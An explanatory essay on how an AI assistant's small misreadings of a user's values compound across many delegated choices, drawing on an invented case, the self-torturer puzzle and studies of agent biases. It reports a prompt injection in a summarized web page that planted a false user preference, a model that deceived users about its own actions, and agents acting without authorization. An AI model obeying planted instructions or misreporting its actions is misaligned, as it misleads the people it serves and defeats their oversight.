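# How small misreadings of a person's values add up across many delegated decisions

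## Delegated decisions, inferred values and the case for tolerating small errors

AI assistants now make many small choices for their users, such as which product to buy, which meeting to move, and which messages to answer and how. To choose well, an assistant has to estimate what the person cares about, and its estimate will often be slightly wrong. One argument in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people want, is that these small errors are tolerable because the person can notice and correct them. This argument is weakest when each error is too small for anyone to object to and the same assistant makes thousands of choices.

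Suppose a woman called Ruth lets an assistant run her shopping, calendar and messages. It does the work well, but it assumes she is slightly more frugal and slightly less sociable than she is. When her friend Tomasz suggests dinner on a Thursday and Ruth has an early start on Friday, the assistant proposes coffee the week after. It buys the cheaper of two birthday presents. It politely declines a colleague's leaving drinks, which would have meant a taxi home, and it doesn't reply to a group chat about a weekend away until the cottage is full. Ruth reads most of this in a daily summary and doesn't object, because she has done each of these things herself before. Two years later she has fewer friends. Two people have stopped inviting her, and she knows a third mainly through messages the assistant wrote. She would have refused this outcome if anyone had offered it to her at the start.

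Ruth is invented, but companies already sell assistants that handle the same range of tasks as hers. Muse, which Meta launched in September 2026, helps with schedules and shopping, sends email and books travel, according to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). OpenAI's agents, called dots, schedule meetings, arrange travel and draw up budgets, as CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* reported the same month. When the technology writer Casey Newton tried one, it turned down a radio show's request that clashed with Newton's schedule, according to a summary of the test in *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). In December, OpenAI's announcement *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* promised that dots "learn what matters to you" and find ways to help before the user asks.

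Ruth is the assistant's principal, the person or organization on whose behalf it decides. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, applies the word to itself, the operators who build products on its models, and the end users. Ruth's case leaves out such complications. It also leaves out conflicts of interest, which a real assistant might have if its maker profits when the user spends. Meta, for example, plans to fund Muse by taking a cut of transactions. Ruth's assistant has no such conflict and only misreads her values slightly.

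A delegated decision is a choice the assistant makes for the principal without asking first. Sending regrets for the leaving drinks was one. OpenAI's announcement gives an example of a decision that is not delegated. A dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* explains that users choose what a dot may do on its own. Ruth has delegated almost all her small decisions, which is much of the point of having an assistant.

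### How an assistant comes to a view of its principal

Ruth's instructions don't cover the weekend at the cottage, so the assistant uses value inference, which means estimating what she wants from her instructions, her past choices and any other evidence it has. Perhaps she turned down three dinners during a busy March and has bought the supermarket's own coffee for years. She might be frugal and like staying in, or she might just have had a bad March and not care about coffee.

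People often misjudge which evidence best conveys their wishes. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) describes an experiment in which subjects could delegate to an AI agent that worked from a prompt they wrote or to one that worked from their past choices. About three-quarters of them communicated their preferences at least as effectively through their choices as through a prompt, but many subjects delegated to the agent that served them worse. They seem to have been wrong about how well the agents performed. Of all the subjects, 82% picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but those who picked the prompt-based agent thought on average that it did better when it actually did worse.

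Instructions also leave some cases undecided. If Ruth writes "keep my weeknights quiet", she has not settled what to do about an old friend's fortieth birthday on a Wednesday. An assistant could ask her, but it may not recognize that it needs to. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) evaluated frontier models and found that they systematically failed to distinguish cases where a user's stated preferences determine an action from cases where they leave it open. An agent built on such a model may take actions that nobody authorized and present them as the user's own preference.

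A model that keeps notes about a user can carry a single remark into later conversations. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, tested five such models. In one set-up, the user mentioned during a chat about an everyday topic, such as a dinner menu or organizing a garage, that they got anxious and were hopeless with numbers and forms. Four of the models wrote this into their notes in at least 99% of episodes, and the fifth did so in 78%. The notes turned a passing remark into a general trait. In later conversations on unrelated topics, four of the five models left out decision-critical information 5 to 14 percentage points more often than they did with neutral memory. But part of that increase came from having had an earlier chat at all. When Cahyono compared the results with the same chat without the remark, only DeepSeek V4 Pro showed a clear increase, of 8 points. The evidence that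 models overgeneralize in their notes is therefore much stronger than the evidence that these notes made the answers worse.

A preference that the user did state had a clearer effect. With the line "Prefers short, simple answers" in memory, the share of answers missing a critical item rose for every model, from between 4% and 16% to between 12% and 64%. Short answers could still include such items. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the model with the worst result, kept a safety warning about a generator's distance from the house in a 23-word answer. Although the line was only about the style of answers, it also led models to choose for the user. On twenty questions where the right answer depends on the user's priorities, such as whether to buy term or whole life insurance, the models named an option without laying out the trade-off in 3% to 38% of answers, compared with at most 3% with neutral memory.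 Asked whether to fly or take the train to Edinburgh with two young children, Gemini said to take the train.

A value-inference error is a gap between what an assistant thinks its principal wants and what the principal actually wants. Ruth's assistant makes two, one about money and one about company. Neither is large, and a stranger who read a week of the assistant's decisions would probably think it understood her well.

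### Errors of value, errors of fact and deception

The assistant could go wrong in several ways when it puts off Ruth's dinner with Tomasz. It may have her Friday meeting down for seven in the morning when the meeting has moved to eleven, an error of fact that checking the right calendar would settle. Or it may have the time right and decline because it undervalues an evening with Tomasz. This error of value won't show up on a calendar, and only Ruth can say what the evening was worth to her. If the assistant tells Ruth that Tomasz cancelled, it has deceived her.

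Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, distinguishes an assistant that knows too little about the world to foresee a side effect from one that knows too little about the person to see that the side effect is bad. For example, an assistant may not know that friends stop inviting someone after the third refusal, or it may know this and wrongly suppose that Ruth won't mind. The first lacks a fact, while the second has misjudged her values. Both would send Tomasz the same message, so someone reading a log of decisions could not tell the two errors apart unless the reasons were also recorded.

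OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, distinguishes execution errors, where the assistant understands the task, from "misaligned goals", where it pursues the wrong objective. Misaligned goals include honest misunderstandings, as when a user asks the assistant to clean up a desktop and it deletes all the files, and cases where a third party has misled the assistant. Cahyono tested a mild version of third-party deception. The user asked for a summary of a web page that contained one line, addressed to AI assistants, falsely saying that the user wanted very short answers and no warnings. Two of the five models saved this as the user's own preference in every episode, and afterwards 93% of one model's answers and 84% of the other's missed a critical item. Claude Haiku 5.5 never saved it.

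Assistants can also deceive users. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had scrapped a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done. Ruth's assistant is honest, and its daily summaries match her email. This makes her position harder in one respect, because checking an assistant's statements against the record catches lies much more reliably than it catches a wrong estimate of how much someone likes company. Cahyono makes a similar point about omissions. When a warning is removed from an answer, every remaining sentence can still be true, so a fact-checker passes it.

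### Why small errors seem tolerable

Ruth's assistant gets her wrong while trying to serve her, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined alignment to include such cases. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, he called the property intent alignment, meaning that an AI tries to do what its principal wants, even if it is sometimes mistaken about what that is. His example from 2018 is an assistant that buys apples because it believes someone likes them, when the person prefers oranges. Christiano counts that assistant as aligned because the word describes its motives rather than its knowledge. By the same test, Ruth's assistant is intent-aligned when it proposes coffee instead of dinner, though OpenAI's scheme would classify the mistake under misaligned goals.

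A corrigible assistant helps the principal find and correct the assistant's mistakes and stay in control. The word often refers narrowly to respecting an off switch. *Corrigibility* (Christiano, 2017) uses it in the broadest sense, which includes keeping people informed about what the AI is doing, sparing them unpleasant surprises and helping them clarify their own preferences. If Ruth remarked that she hadn't seen Tomasz since the spring, a corrigible assistant would tell her that it had declined four of his invitations, ask whether it had been right to decline them, and handle the fifth differently. The controls on current products cover part of this. A dot's user can review its work, give feedback and pause it at any time, but Ruth would still have to notice a mistake before she could use these controls to correct it.

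The case for tolerating small errors combines these two ideas. An assistant with a rough picture of Ruth will sometimes choose badly. When she sees a bad choice and objects, the assistant treats her objection as information about her and changes, because it was trying to do what she wanted all along. Like a new human assistant, it does not need an exact model of her values on the first day. Its willingness to accept correction does not depend on getting her tastes right, either. Christiano argues that even an inaccurate model of a person is good enough to predict that she wants the off button to work and does not want to hear lies, which is one of his reasons for expecting corrigible systems to improve over time. On this view, an assistant can be wrong about small matters like olive oil, presents and Thursdays and still be safe to keep, because Ruth will complain about the errors that matter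 to her.

### What correction needs

All of this requires something that Ruth can see. Every principal has a threshold of notice, the size below which she does not notice or object to a deviation in a single decision. Coffee instead of dinner falls below Ruth's threshold. She judges the assistant's choices one at a time, and each one passes. She would object to the drift, the cumulative shift that many small deviations produce, but no single entry in the daily summary shows it.

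The assistant could ask Ruth instead of waiting for her to complain. Christiano expects an aligned assistant to decide whether to ask by weighing how important the choice is to the person, how confident it is in its guess and how annoying the question would be. He grants that it may misjudge when to interrupt. Even if it judges correctly, a question about one Thursday dinner may not be worth interrupting Ruth for. The matter is also too small for her to object to, so neither of them brings it up.

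Incidents with deployed agents show the same difficulty. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, sorted 695 documented failures into twelve types and found that those which develop over long use are rarely visible in a single exchange. In one case, a Claude agent ran an office vending business for three weeks. Customers talked it into one discount after another until it had set prices to zero, given away stock and bought a live fish, and the business went broke. The loss showed up in the business's accounts, but Ruth has no comparable record of damage to her friendships. Wang and colleagues coded 56 of the 695 incidents as accumulated drift in behavior and 152 as errors that went unnoticed until they had affected later actions or other people. These counts cover only publicly recorded incidents, so they don't measure how common each failure is. Quiet failures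 are probably the most underreported, since the repositories collect cases that caused harm or controversy and somebody had to recognize the harm first. Wang and colleagues also describe how people supervise agents less after months of uneventful operation, and Ruth, whose assistant has never embarrassed her, has little reason to read its summary closely.

Four questions determine how worrying her case is. They also apply to companies and whole societies if small nudges in each interaction compound across a population, as *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues.

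How much small errors add up depends on whether they share a direction. An assistant that declines one dinner too many this week and accepts one too many the next has made two mistakes but left Ruth's social life about where it was. Errors that vary like this are noise, while an average error that pushes many decisions the same way is bias. The example assumes that Ruth's assistant is biased, but whether real assistants are biased has to be measured.

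Ruth doesn't notice the individual errors, but someone reviewing two years of decisions might find a pattern. The reviewer would need to compare each decision with the right one, and it is not clear who could judge what the right one was for several hundred dinners.

The assistant's errors can reinforce themselves because it treats past choices as evidence of what Ruth values, and by the second year it has made most of the choices in her calendar itself. If it has filled her calendar with quiet evenings, it may conclude that she enjoys them.

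Correction may not work if the principal changes. After two years, Ruth may have grown used to staying in. If asked then whether the assistant understood her, she might truthfully say yes, although the Ruth who set it up would have said no.

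## How deviations too small to notice add up

It is easiest to work out whether small errors cancel or accumulate when they are measured in money. For example, the owner of a catering firm might leave the ordering of supplies to an assistant. The assistant makes 10,000 purchases a year of about $20 each, and for each one there is an amount the owner would have spent if she had thought about it. The assistant slightly overestimates how much she cares about quality, so it has a bias, spending an average of $0.20 too much per purchase. The error also varies from one purchase to the next. This variation, or noise, has a standard deviation of $2, so if the errors follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of them lie within $2 of the average.

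If every decision has the same bias b, plus noise with standard deviation s, then after N decisions the bias totals Nb. The noise partly cancels. If the noise in each decision is independent, the variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up to Ns², so the total noise has a standard deviation of s√N. The total bias equals that standard deviation when N = (s/b)². After that the bias is larger, and the gap keeps growing.

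For the caterer, (2/0.20)² is 100 purchases, or about four days of ordering. By then the bias has added $20 to the bill, and the noise has typically moved it another $20 up or down. After a year the bias comes to $2,000 and the noise to about $200, so the firm overspends by between $1,600 and $2,400 in about 19 years out of 20.

The owner would not guess this from a few dozen receipts. The bias is 1% of the price of a typical purchase and a tenth the size of the random noise. If the errors follow a bell curve, the assistant spends less than she would have on 46% of purchases, so slight overspending and slight underspending look equally common.

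A smaller bias takes much longer to matter, because the number of purchases it needs to match the noise grows with the square of the noise-to-bias ratio. If the assistant overspent by two cents per purchase instead of twenty, the bias would take the whole year's 10,000 purchases to match the noise. It would then total $200 out of $200,000, which the owner could reasonably ignore.

### Errors that go wrong together

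The calculation so far assumes that errors are independent. An assistant's errors probably are not, because it uses the same model, notes and picture of the principal for every decision. Suppose that any two errors have a correlation of r. Each pair of decisions then adds to the variance of the total, which becomes Ns²[1 + (N − 1)r]. With r = 0.01, the caterer's typical noise after a year rises from $200 to about $2,010.

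| Purchases | Total bias | Typical noise, independent errors | Typical noise, correlation of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.20 | $2 | $2 |
| 100 | $20 | $20 | $28 |
| 1,000 | $200 | $63 | $210 |
| 10,000 | $2,000 | $200 | $2,010 |

A correlation of 0.01 between errors is far too weak to see by comparing two purchases. It has such a large effect because all the errors share a small component, with a standard deviation of s√r, here $0.20, that never averages out. The errors in ten thousand purchases with this correlation cancel only as well as those in 99 independent purchases, and adding more purchases hardly improves on that.

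A shared component of this kind biases the decisions made for one person in a direction nobody knows in advance. One caterer's assistant might spend twenty cents too much on every order and another's twenty cents too little, because each slightly misunderstood its caterer in the first week. A developer who averaged the errors over thousands of customers would find no bias, even though nearly every customer's assistant had one.

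How long a correlation lasts can matter more than how strong it is. Suppose each error has a correlation of 0.9 with the next one, 0.81 with the one after that, and so on, so that the assistant has temporary good and bad spells. Typical noise after 10,000 purchases is then about $870, less than half of what a permanent correlation of 0.01 produces.

These sums also depend on old errors continuing to count. They do in the accounts, where a dollar overspent in January is still missing in December. Other totals partly recover. If 1% of the accumulated deviation disappeared with each decision, the total bias would level off at a hundred times the bias in a single decision, however long the assistant worked. Ruth's friendships are probably somewhere in between. Tomasz may forget two refused dinners by the summer, but once he has stopped inviting her, time alone won't make him start again.

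### Why each error looks harmless

If the best number of evenings out for Ruth is 100 a year, she would be almost as happy with 99. The same is true near any smooth optimum, because the curve of benefit is flat at the top. An error of size e causes a loss of about ke², where k measures how sharply the curve bends, so an error half as large causes a quarter of the loss.

The total loss from N such errors depends on whether they affect separate things or the same thing. Slightly wrong birthday presents for forty people are separate errors, because each present has its own best choice, so the losses add up to Nke². Forty missed evenings all come out of the same year, so they add to one running total, as small errors about savings or health also do. That total ends up Ne away from the best value, and the loss is k(Ne)², which is N times the loss from separate errors. Forty missed evenings therefore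 do Ruth 1,600 times as much harm as one. The fortieth alone does 79 times as much harm as the first, though the two look the same in her daily summary.

The factor of N holds only if the curve for the total bends as sharply as the curve for a single decision. Some totals have flatter curves, and if the curve bent only 1/N as sharply, the two losses would be equal. The argument also doesn't apply to someone who is already far from her best value, because the curve is steep there and even one more error causes a loss she might notice.

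Which errors are most worth fixing also changes when they add up in a running total. For separate purchases, the expected loss from an error is proportional to b² + s², which for the caterer is 0.04 + 4, so noise accounts for 99% of it. For the year's total, the expected loss is proportional to N²b² + Ns², or 4,000,000 + 40,000, so bias accounts for 99%. Halving the assistant's noise would cut the average squared error per purchase by 74%, but it would cut the expected loss on the yearly total by less than 1%.

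Economists made a related argument about whole markets in the 1980s. George Akerlof and Janet Yellen (1985) called behavior near-rational if the amount a person or firm loses by it after a shock is proportional only to the square of the shock. They showed that when some firms follow a near-rational rule of thumb, a change in the money supply can affect the economy in proportion to the size of that change. Their model relied on limited competition and on firms that pay high wages to get better work. Jones and Stock (1987), in *Demand Disturbances and Aggregate Fluctuations*, found that neither assumption was necessary.

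In their model, one firm hires until another worker would add no profit, while the other follows a rule of hiring more workers when demand rises and fewer when it falls. The second firm hires the wrong number of workers, but near the optimum an extra worker brings in almost exactly what he costs, so its lost profit is proportional to the square of the hiring error. Total employment, however, moves roughly in proportion to the shock to demand. If the shock is half as large, the firm loses a quarter as much, while the effect on employment only halves. A smaller shock therefore gives the firm less reason to abandon its rule, and the effect on employment is larger compared with the firm's loss.

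A demand shock pushes all the firms that follow the rule in the same direction, much as a bias pushes all of an assistant's decisions. The main difference is who bears the losses. Jones and Stock mention a companion paper in which Akerlof and Yellen collected cases where actions that do almost no harm to the individual greatly harm or benefit society. Although Ruth bears most of the harm from her assistant's errors herself, any single error gives her hardly more reason to act than the firm has.

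### Accepting every step and rejecting the result

Ruth doesn't object because objecting isn't worth the effort. But a person who approves every step seems to have approved the result, which raises the question of whether she can consistently object to it. Philosophers discuss this as a question of dynamic choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice*, dynamic choice becomes a problem when a series of choices serves someone badly even though each choice seems well suited to her concerns.

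In the simplest case, small differences add up unnoticed because a person's senses are limited. Economists usually assume that indifference is transitive, so that someone who is indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, is also indifferent between A and C. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, objected that people cannot discriminate finely enough for that. His example is a person who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. Suppose there are 401 cups, running from one cube to five, each with a hundredth of a cube more sugar than the one before. The person can't taste the difference between neighboring cups and is indifferent between them, but prefers the first cup to the last.

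Luce called this pattern of preferences a semiorder. In its usual numerical form, every option has a value, and a person prefers one option to another only if its value is higher by more than a fixed threshold. Preference is still transitive, though indifference is not. The threshold corresponds to Ruth's threshold of notice. Each change she lets pass can be almost as large as the threshold, so a hundred of them can move her by almost a hundred times that amount.

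The coffee example shows that a person can sincerely accept each of 400 changes and still sincerely reject their sum. A second consideration is enough to explain why the changes would all go in one direction. Suppose Ruth ignores differences in company that are too small to matter and chooses whichever option is more convenient. The less sociable option usually saves some trouble, so she picks it, and then picks a slightly less sociable one over that. She endorses each step, but together they take her from a full social life to an empty one, even though she would immediately choose the full one if she compared the two directly.

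*The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1994), a reprint of a 1990 paper by the philosopher Warren Quinn, describes a medical device that passes an electric current through the wearer's body. Its dial has settings from 0 to 1,000, so close together that the wearer feels no difference between neighboring ones. Each week he may advance the dial by one setting and receive $10,000, and he can never turn it back. He seems to have a good reason to advance every week. But the high settings are very painful, and by the last one he would gladly return all the money, which White (2017) calculates as $10,000,000, to have the device turned off.

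The self-torturer knows what is coming, because Quinn gives him a period each week to try any setting he likes before the dial goes back to where it was. If the puzzle is sound, an informed person with ordinary preferences can have a reason to take every step and a much stronger reason to avoid the result. Quinn thought most people were in this position in some part of their lives. For example, one more bite won't make anyone look fatter, but many bites will. Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013) quotes him suggesting a similar connection between "pleasurable moments of idleness and wasted lives".

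### Is any single step a mistake?

In the 2012 paper *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, the philosophers Tenenbaum and Raffman argued that the self-torturer need not go wrong at any particular point, contrary to the view that he must and that a good adviser would tell him where. They compare his situation with writing a book. On many afternoons, the writer would rather read the newspaper than work. If she reads it whenever she prefers to, she will never finish the book. Yet nobody could point to the afternoon on which she should have worked, because she could have missed any one of them and still finished.

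Tenenbaum and Raffman call an aim a vague project when no single moment completes it and a person can judge its success only over an extended period. A person with such a project must do enough of the relevant things, and on any given occasion she may do one of them even when something else would be better for that moment alone. On this account, the self-torturer's project is to live relatively free of pain. He must stop in time, but he may stop at any of many settings. If he never stops, his pattern of choices is irrational even though no single choice is. Tenenbaum and Raffman call this top-down irrationality.

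They also require any solution to distinguish a series of offers from a single offer. Suppose researchers offer a man with mild back pain $100,000 to take one injection that worsens it imperceptibly. He should probably accept, even if a long series of injections would be terrible. Their most useful variation for Ruth's case is a self-torturer with amnesia. He doesn't remember the earlier steps, thinks his pain comes from an accident, and has no reason to expect another offer. He accepts the money each time and ends in agony, yet he seems to have been perfectly reasonable throughout.

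A daily summary puts Ruth in much the same position as someone with amnesia. It shows her one coffee in place of one dinner, but not the thirty such substitutions before it or the forty to come. Given only that evidence, she is right to let it pass. Even an assistant that perfectly predicted what she would choose on each occasion taken alone could give her a year she would have refused, though no one could find an error about her values in any single decision. An assistant that serves a vague project has to know how the whole series of decisions is going.

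A simple argument against Tenenbaum and Raffman is that if a thousand steps together do more harm than good, then the average step does more harm than good, so at least one of them was a mistake. This is valid if the value of the series is the sum of the values that its steps have in isolation. Tenenbaum and Raffman deny that assumption, and most of the dispute is about it. *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) also challenges their view, by questioning whether the projects are vague at all. A person's interest in avoiding pain is a matter of degree, with less pain always better, and a writer normally wants her book to be as good as possible, rather than "good enough" by some vague standard.

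Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, defends the ordinary theory in more detail. He treats the puzzle as a version of the ancient paradox of the heap. Removing one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, but a few grains are not a heap, so the principle must fail somewhere, even if nobody can say where. Similarly, the principle that the money always makes one more step worthwhile must fail at some setting. Elson illustrates this with a precise version in which the money is worth 5 units per step and the pain grows by about a third with each one. The best place to stop is setting 10, where the self-torturer is about 32 units ahead. The eleventh step leaves him less than one unit worse off. At setting 16 he is worse off than if he had never started, and at 20 he is about 200 units down.

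Real preferences are less precise than these curves, so there is a range of best stopping points, and Elson recommends stopping anywhere within it. He admits he has not solved the version in which the steps are truly imperceptible. If pain is bad only because of how it feels, it is hard to see why anyone should refuse $10,000 to avoid a difference he can't feel. This problem matters less for Ruth than for the self-torturer, because she can tell dinner from coffee, and a friendship is worth more to her than her feelings on any one Thursday.

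Some of Ruth's losses may have a different structure, though. Tenenbaum and Raffman describe a smoker for whom each cigarette carries a small, independent chance of causing the mutation that leads to cancer. The hundredth cigarette then involves the same trade-off as the first, so there is no tipping point of the kind Elson describes. Similarly, if each refusal had an independent 0.5% chance of making a friend give up on Ruth, she would have a 63% chance of losing that friend over 200 refusals. The refusal that ended the friendship would have been no worse a decision than the others.

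Whichever account is right, someone reviewing an assistant's decisions is unlikely to get far by looking for the one that should have gone differently. On Elson's account there is a bad step but the reviewer cannot locate it, and on Tenenbaum and Raffman's there may be none. Setting a target for the total is more promising. Some philosophers have proposed something similar for the self-torturer, who should pick a setting in advance and stop there. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that someone who planned to stop at 25 but stops at 26, richer and feeling no worse, has done nothing irrational. That seems right about a person who can be trusted to stop soon afterwards, but an assistant with a slight bias may keep going, so Ruth might sensibly tell hers to accept at least six invitations a month. Whether the ideal number is six or seven makes little difference, since errors near the optimum do little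 harm as long as they don't keep growing.

### Gains that grow at the same rate

All this leaves out the time that delegating saves. Suppose the assistant saves the caterer three minutes on every order and she values her time at $20 an hour. That is $1 per order, or $10,000 a year. Even if she got nothing for the extra $2,000 she spent on supplies, she would be $8,000 better off. The value of the time saved and the loss from bias both grow in proportion to the number of orders, so if delegating one order is worthwhile, so is delegating 10,000.

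Delegation can be worthwhile even when the accumulated error is large. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) compares the losses and gains a principal should expect from an agent's decisions with those she should expect from her own. An agent with somewhat different values can be the better choice if it knows more than she does or has better options. In one of the paper's examples, Alice decides whether to open boxes with random payoffs and has access to three of them. Bob has the same beliefs and values but has access to five. From the payoffs listed, Alice can expect about 0.67 per box on her own and 1.9 if Bob decides. She would still gain if Bob charged her a fee smaller than the difference.

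Herrmann and colleagues also prove a stricter result, that a principal who would hand over any decision, whatever it was about, needs an agent whose preferences nearly match her own. Ruth has not gone that far, but she has moved towards it by delegating almost all her small decisions. She may have an excellent case for delegating the groceries and still have a poor one for delegating her invitations.

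Their framework scores decisions separately, and they leave sequences of decisions to future work. The comparison can come out differently when benefits and harms are totaled across decisions. Suppose each decision Ruth delegates brings her a benefit 100 times as large as the harm from the first error. After N decisions, the total benefit has grown in proportion to N, but the harm from the accumulated deviation has grown in proportion to N². The fifty-first decision adds slightly more harm than benefit, and after a hundred decisions the net benefit is zero. An evaluation of only the first ten decisions would have found ten times as much benefit as harm.

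The caterer can at least put a dollar value on her time and compare it with her overspending. Ruth gains quiet evenings and a tidy inbox but loses friends, and it isn't obvious that any amount of quiet or tidiness makes up for that. The self-torturer also gains something real at every step, yet he ends with ten million dollars that he would give back to be rid of the pain. Tenenbaum and Raffman describe his preferences as discontinuous, because money compensates him for pain only up to a vague limit. If Ruth feels the same way about her friends, adding up the minutes she has saved will not show whether she is better off.

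Ruth might have lost some of those friends even without the assistant. People who make their own decisions also turn down dinners when they are tired, and they have their own biases. The assistant's contribution to Ruth's drift is the difference between its bias and the one she would have had. If the caterer overspent by $0.50 an order when she did the buying herself, an assistant that overspends by $0.20 brings her yearly spending $3,000 closer to what she wanted.

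## What assistants get wrong about people, and whether the errors point the same way

The simplest way to find out whether a model's errors about people point the same way is to ask it what a particular person would say and then ask the person. A digital twin is a language model that is given information about one real person and answers as that person would. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compared twins with their originals in 19 preregistered studies, with the outcomes fixed in advance. The participants had already answered more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and attitudes to money, and the model, usually GPT-4.1, received all their answers. People and twins then answered the same new questions, on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods, which gave 164 outcomes to compare.

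The twins' answers had an average correlation of only 0.20 with the people's own. A correlation of 1 would mean that the twins reproduced the differences between people perfectly, and 0 would mean that they missed them entirely. Peng and colleagues also measured accuracy, defined as 1 minus the average gap between a twin's answer and the person's, as a fraction of the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 scores 0.83.

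| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Random answers score 0.629, because a guess on a short scale is rarely very far off. A model given no information about the person scores 0.734, so almost nine-tenths of the twins' advantage over guessing comes from general patterns in how people answer. The difference in scores between using the full profile and using the 14 demographic facts was too small to be statistically significant.

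The extra detail did help the model rank people. Peng and colleagues imagine two people with similar backgrounds who rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins built only from their demographics might answer 3 for both, while twins built from full profiles might answer 3 and 5. The second pair is in the right order, but each answer is still one point off. The order may be all a market researcher needs, but an assistant has to get the level right. It does Ruth little good if her assistant correctly ranks her as more sociable than her neighbor but underestimates how sociable they both are.

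Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) got better results in *Synthetic Personalities*. They built twins of 500 people from a long-running German household survey, and the best models and settings reached a correlation of 0.59 and an accuracy of 78.8%. More information about a person helped, with diminishing returns. These twins probably did better partly because they were tested on questions from the same survey as the answers given to the models, whereas Peng and colleagues ran new studies. A real assistant faces both kinds of question, since reordering Ruth's coffee is much like predicting one more answer in a familiar survey, and deciding about a weekend in a cottage is more like a new study.

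### Why unusual people get the largest errors

On 154 of the 164 outcomes in the 19 studies, the twins' answers varied less than the people's did. The twins' answers were also closer to the model's default, the answers it gives when it knows nothing about the person, than to those of the people they represented. The average gap was 17.5% of the scale between a twin and the default, and 25.2% between a twin and its own human. Statisticians call this shrinkage. The model starts from a general expectation about people and doesn't move far enough toward the individual.

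Suppose an assistant's default is 60 evenings out a year, and it moves halfway from there to what each customer wants. Ruth, who wants 100, gets 80. A man who wants 20 gets 40, and a woman who wants 60 gets 60. If a person is a distance d from the default and the assistant covers a fraction w of it, the remaining error is (1 − w)d, so the error grows in proportion to how unusual the person is. The errors average zero across these three customers, but Ruth still gets 20 fewer evenings out than she wants every year.

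Some shrinkage is sensible. If the assistant has seen only three refusals in a busy March, a guess near the average will usually be more accurate than one based on March alone. The default should matter less as evidence accumulates, but these twins stayed near it even with 500 answers. A developer judged on average accuracy may also have little reason to fix this, because most customers are fairly close to the default and lose little.

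The default can differ from people's average view, and then the errors don't cancel even across customers. The twins' average answer differed significantly from the people's on 105 of the 164 outcomes. Compared with the people they modeled, twins were more likely to think that people are fair, more willing to pay taxes for health care, more accepting of hiring algorithms and less bothered by targeted advertising. They also answered factual questions perfectly where the people made mistakes. An assistant that underestimates how much targeted advertising bothers its principal might accept tracking that the principal would refuse, on one website after another.

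Twins were also somewhat more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate political views. Some of the mismatch arises because people don't always repeat their own answers. In an earlier test on the same group, twins matched people's answers 88% as accurately as people matched their own when asked again. This inconsistency limits how much of the error anyone could remove, but it doesn't explain why the twins' errors so often lean toward the default.

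Predicting choices with money at stake went a little better. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, 267 people chose between 13 pairs of lotteries, wrote a prompt describing their preferences, and then chose between 13 new pairs. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 74% of the new choices from the old choices and 71% from the prompt, where random guessing would get 50%. Two past choices were as informative as a whole prompt. The prompts fell short mostly because of how people wrote them, since prompts written by an AI predicted about as well as the full set of choices. GPT-5.4 gave similar results, but Claude was more likely to follow the prompt when a person's prompt and past choices pointed to different lotteries.

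About a quarter of the predictions from past choices were still wrong. The people who were harder to predict more often broke the standard economic theory of choice under risk. For example, someone might take a sure sum over a larger one that was only likely, then switch to the larger one when the chances of both fall by the same factor. Economists have documented this pattern for decades, and the theory counts it as inconsistent. The difficulty was greater when the model had only a prompt. These results would fit a model that by default treats people as more consistent than they are, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

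### Where a product sits on the page

Shopping experiments can separate the causes of an agent's choices because researchers can rearrange the shop. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online store that showed eight products in two rows of four. They generated 500 versions of the page for each of eight categories, such as toothpaste and washing machines. They randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and which products carried labels like "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick". Because these changes were random, any link between a product's position and an agent's choice had to come from the agent.

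In one test, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose products for a typical person with no stated requirements. All three favored the top row, but GPT-4.1 favored the left-hand column, Claude the two middle columns and Gemini the two on the right. Claude picked one product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. With Claude choosing, a seller whose product moved up a row could have more than doubled its price without losing sales. With Gemini, the seller could have raised it by 17%.

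Telling the agents to ignore position made no significant difference for Claude or GPT-4.1. It reduced Gemini's preference for the top row by about a third but strengthened its preference for the third column. The position effects also persisted when the agents received a plain ranked list instead of a picture of the page.

The models also differed in which products they chose. With positions shuffled, Claude chose the Fitbit Inspire fitness watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini each chose it about 25% of the time. Nothing in the request favored that watch, so a customer who states no preference gets the model's default, which changes if they switch assistants.

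An assistant's defaults may change even if a person stays with the same product. While Allouah and colleagues were writing their paper, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. The preview had slightly disfavored products in the top row, while the release clearly favored them. One Fitbit's share also fell by 25 percentage points, and a different office lamp became the most popular. For someone who delegates for years, such updates may undo corrections they have already made, but a bias that changes direction every few months also adds up to less than one that lasts.

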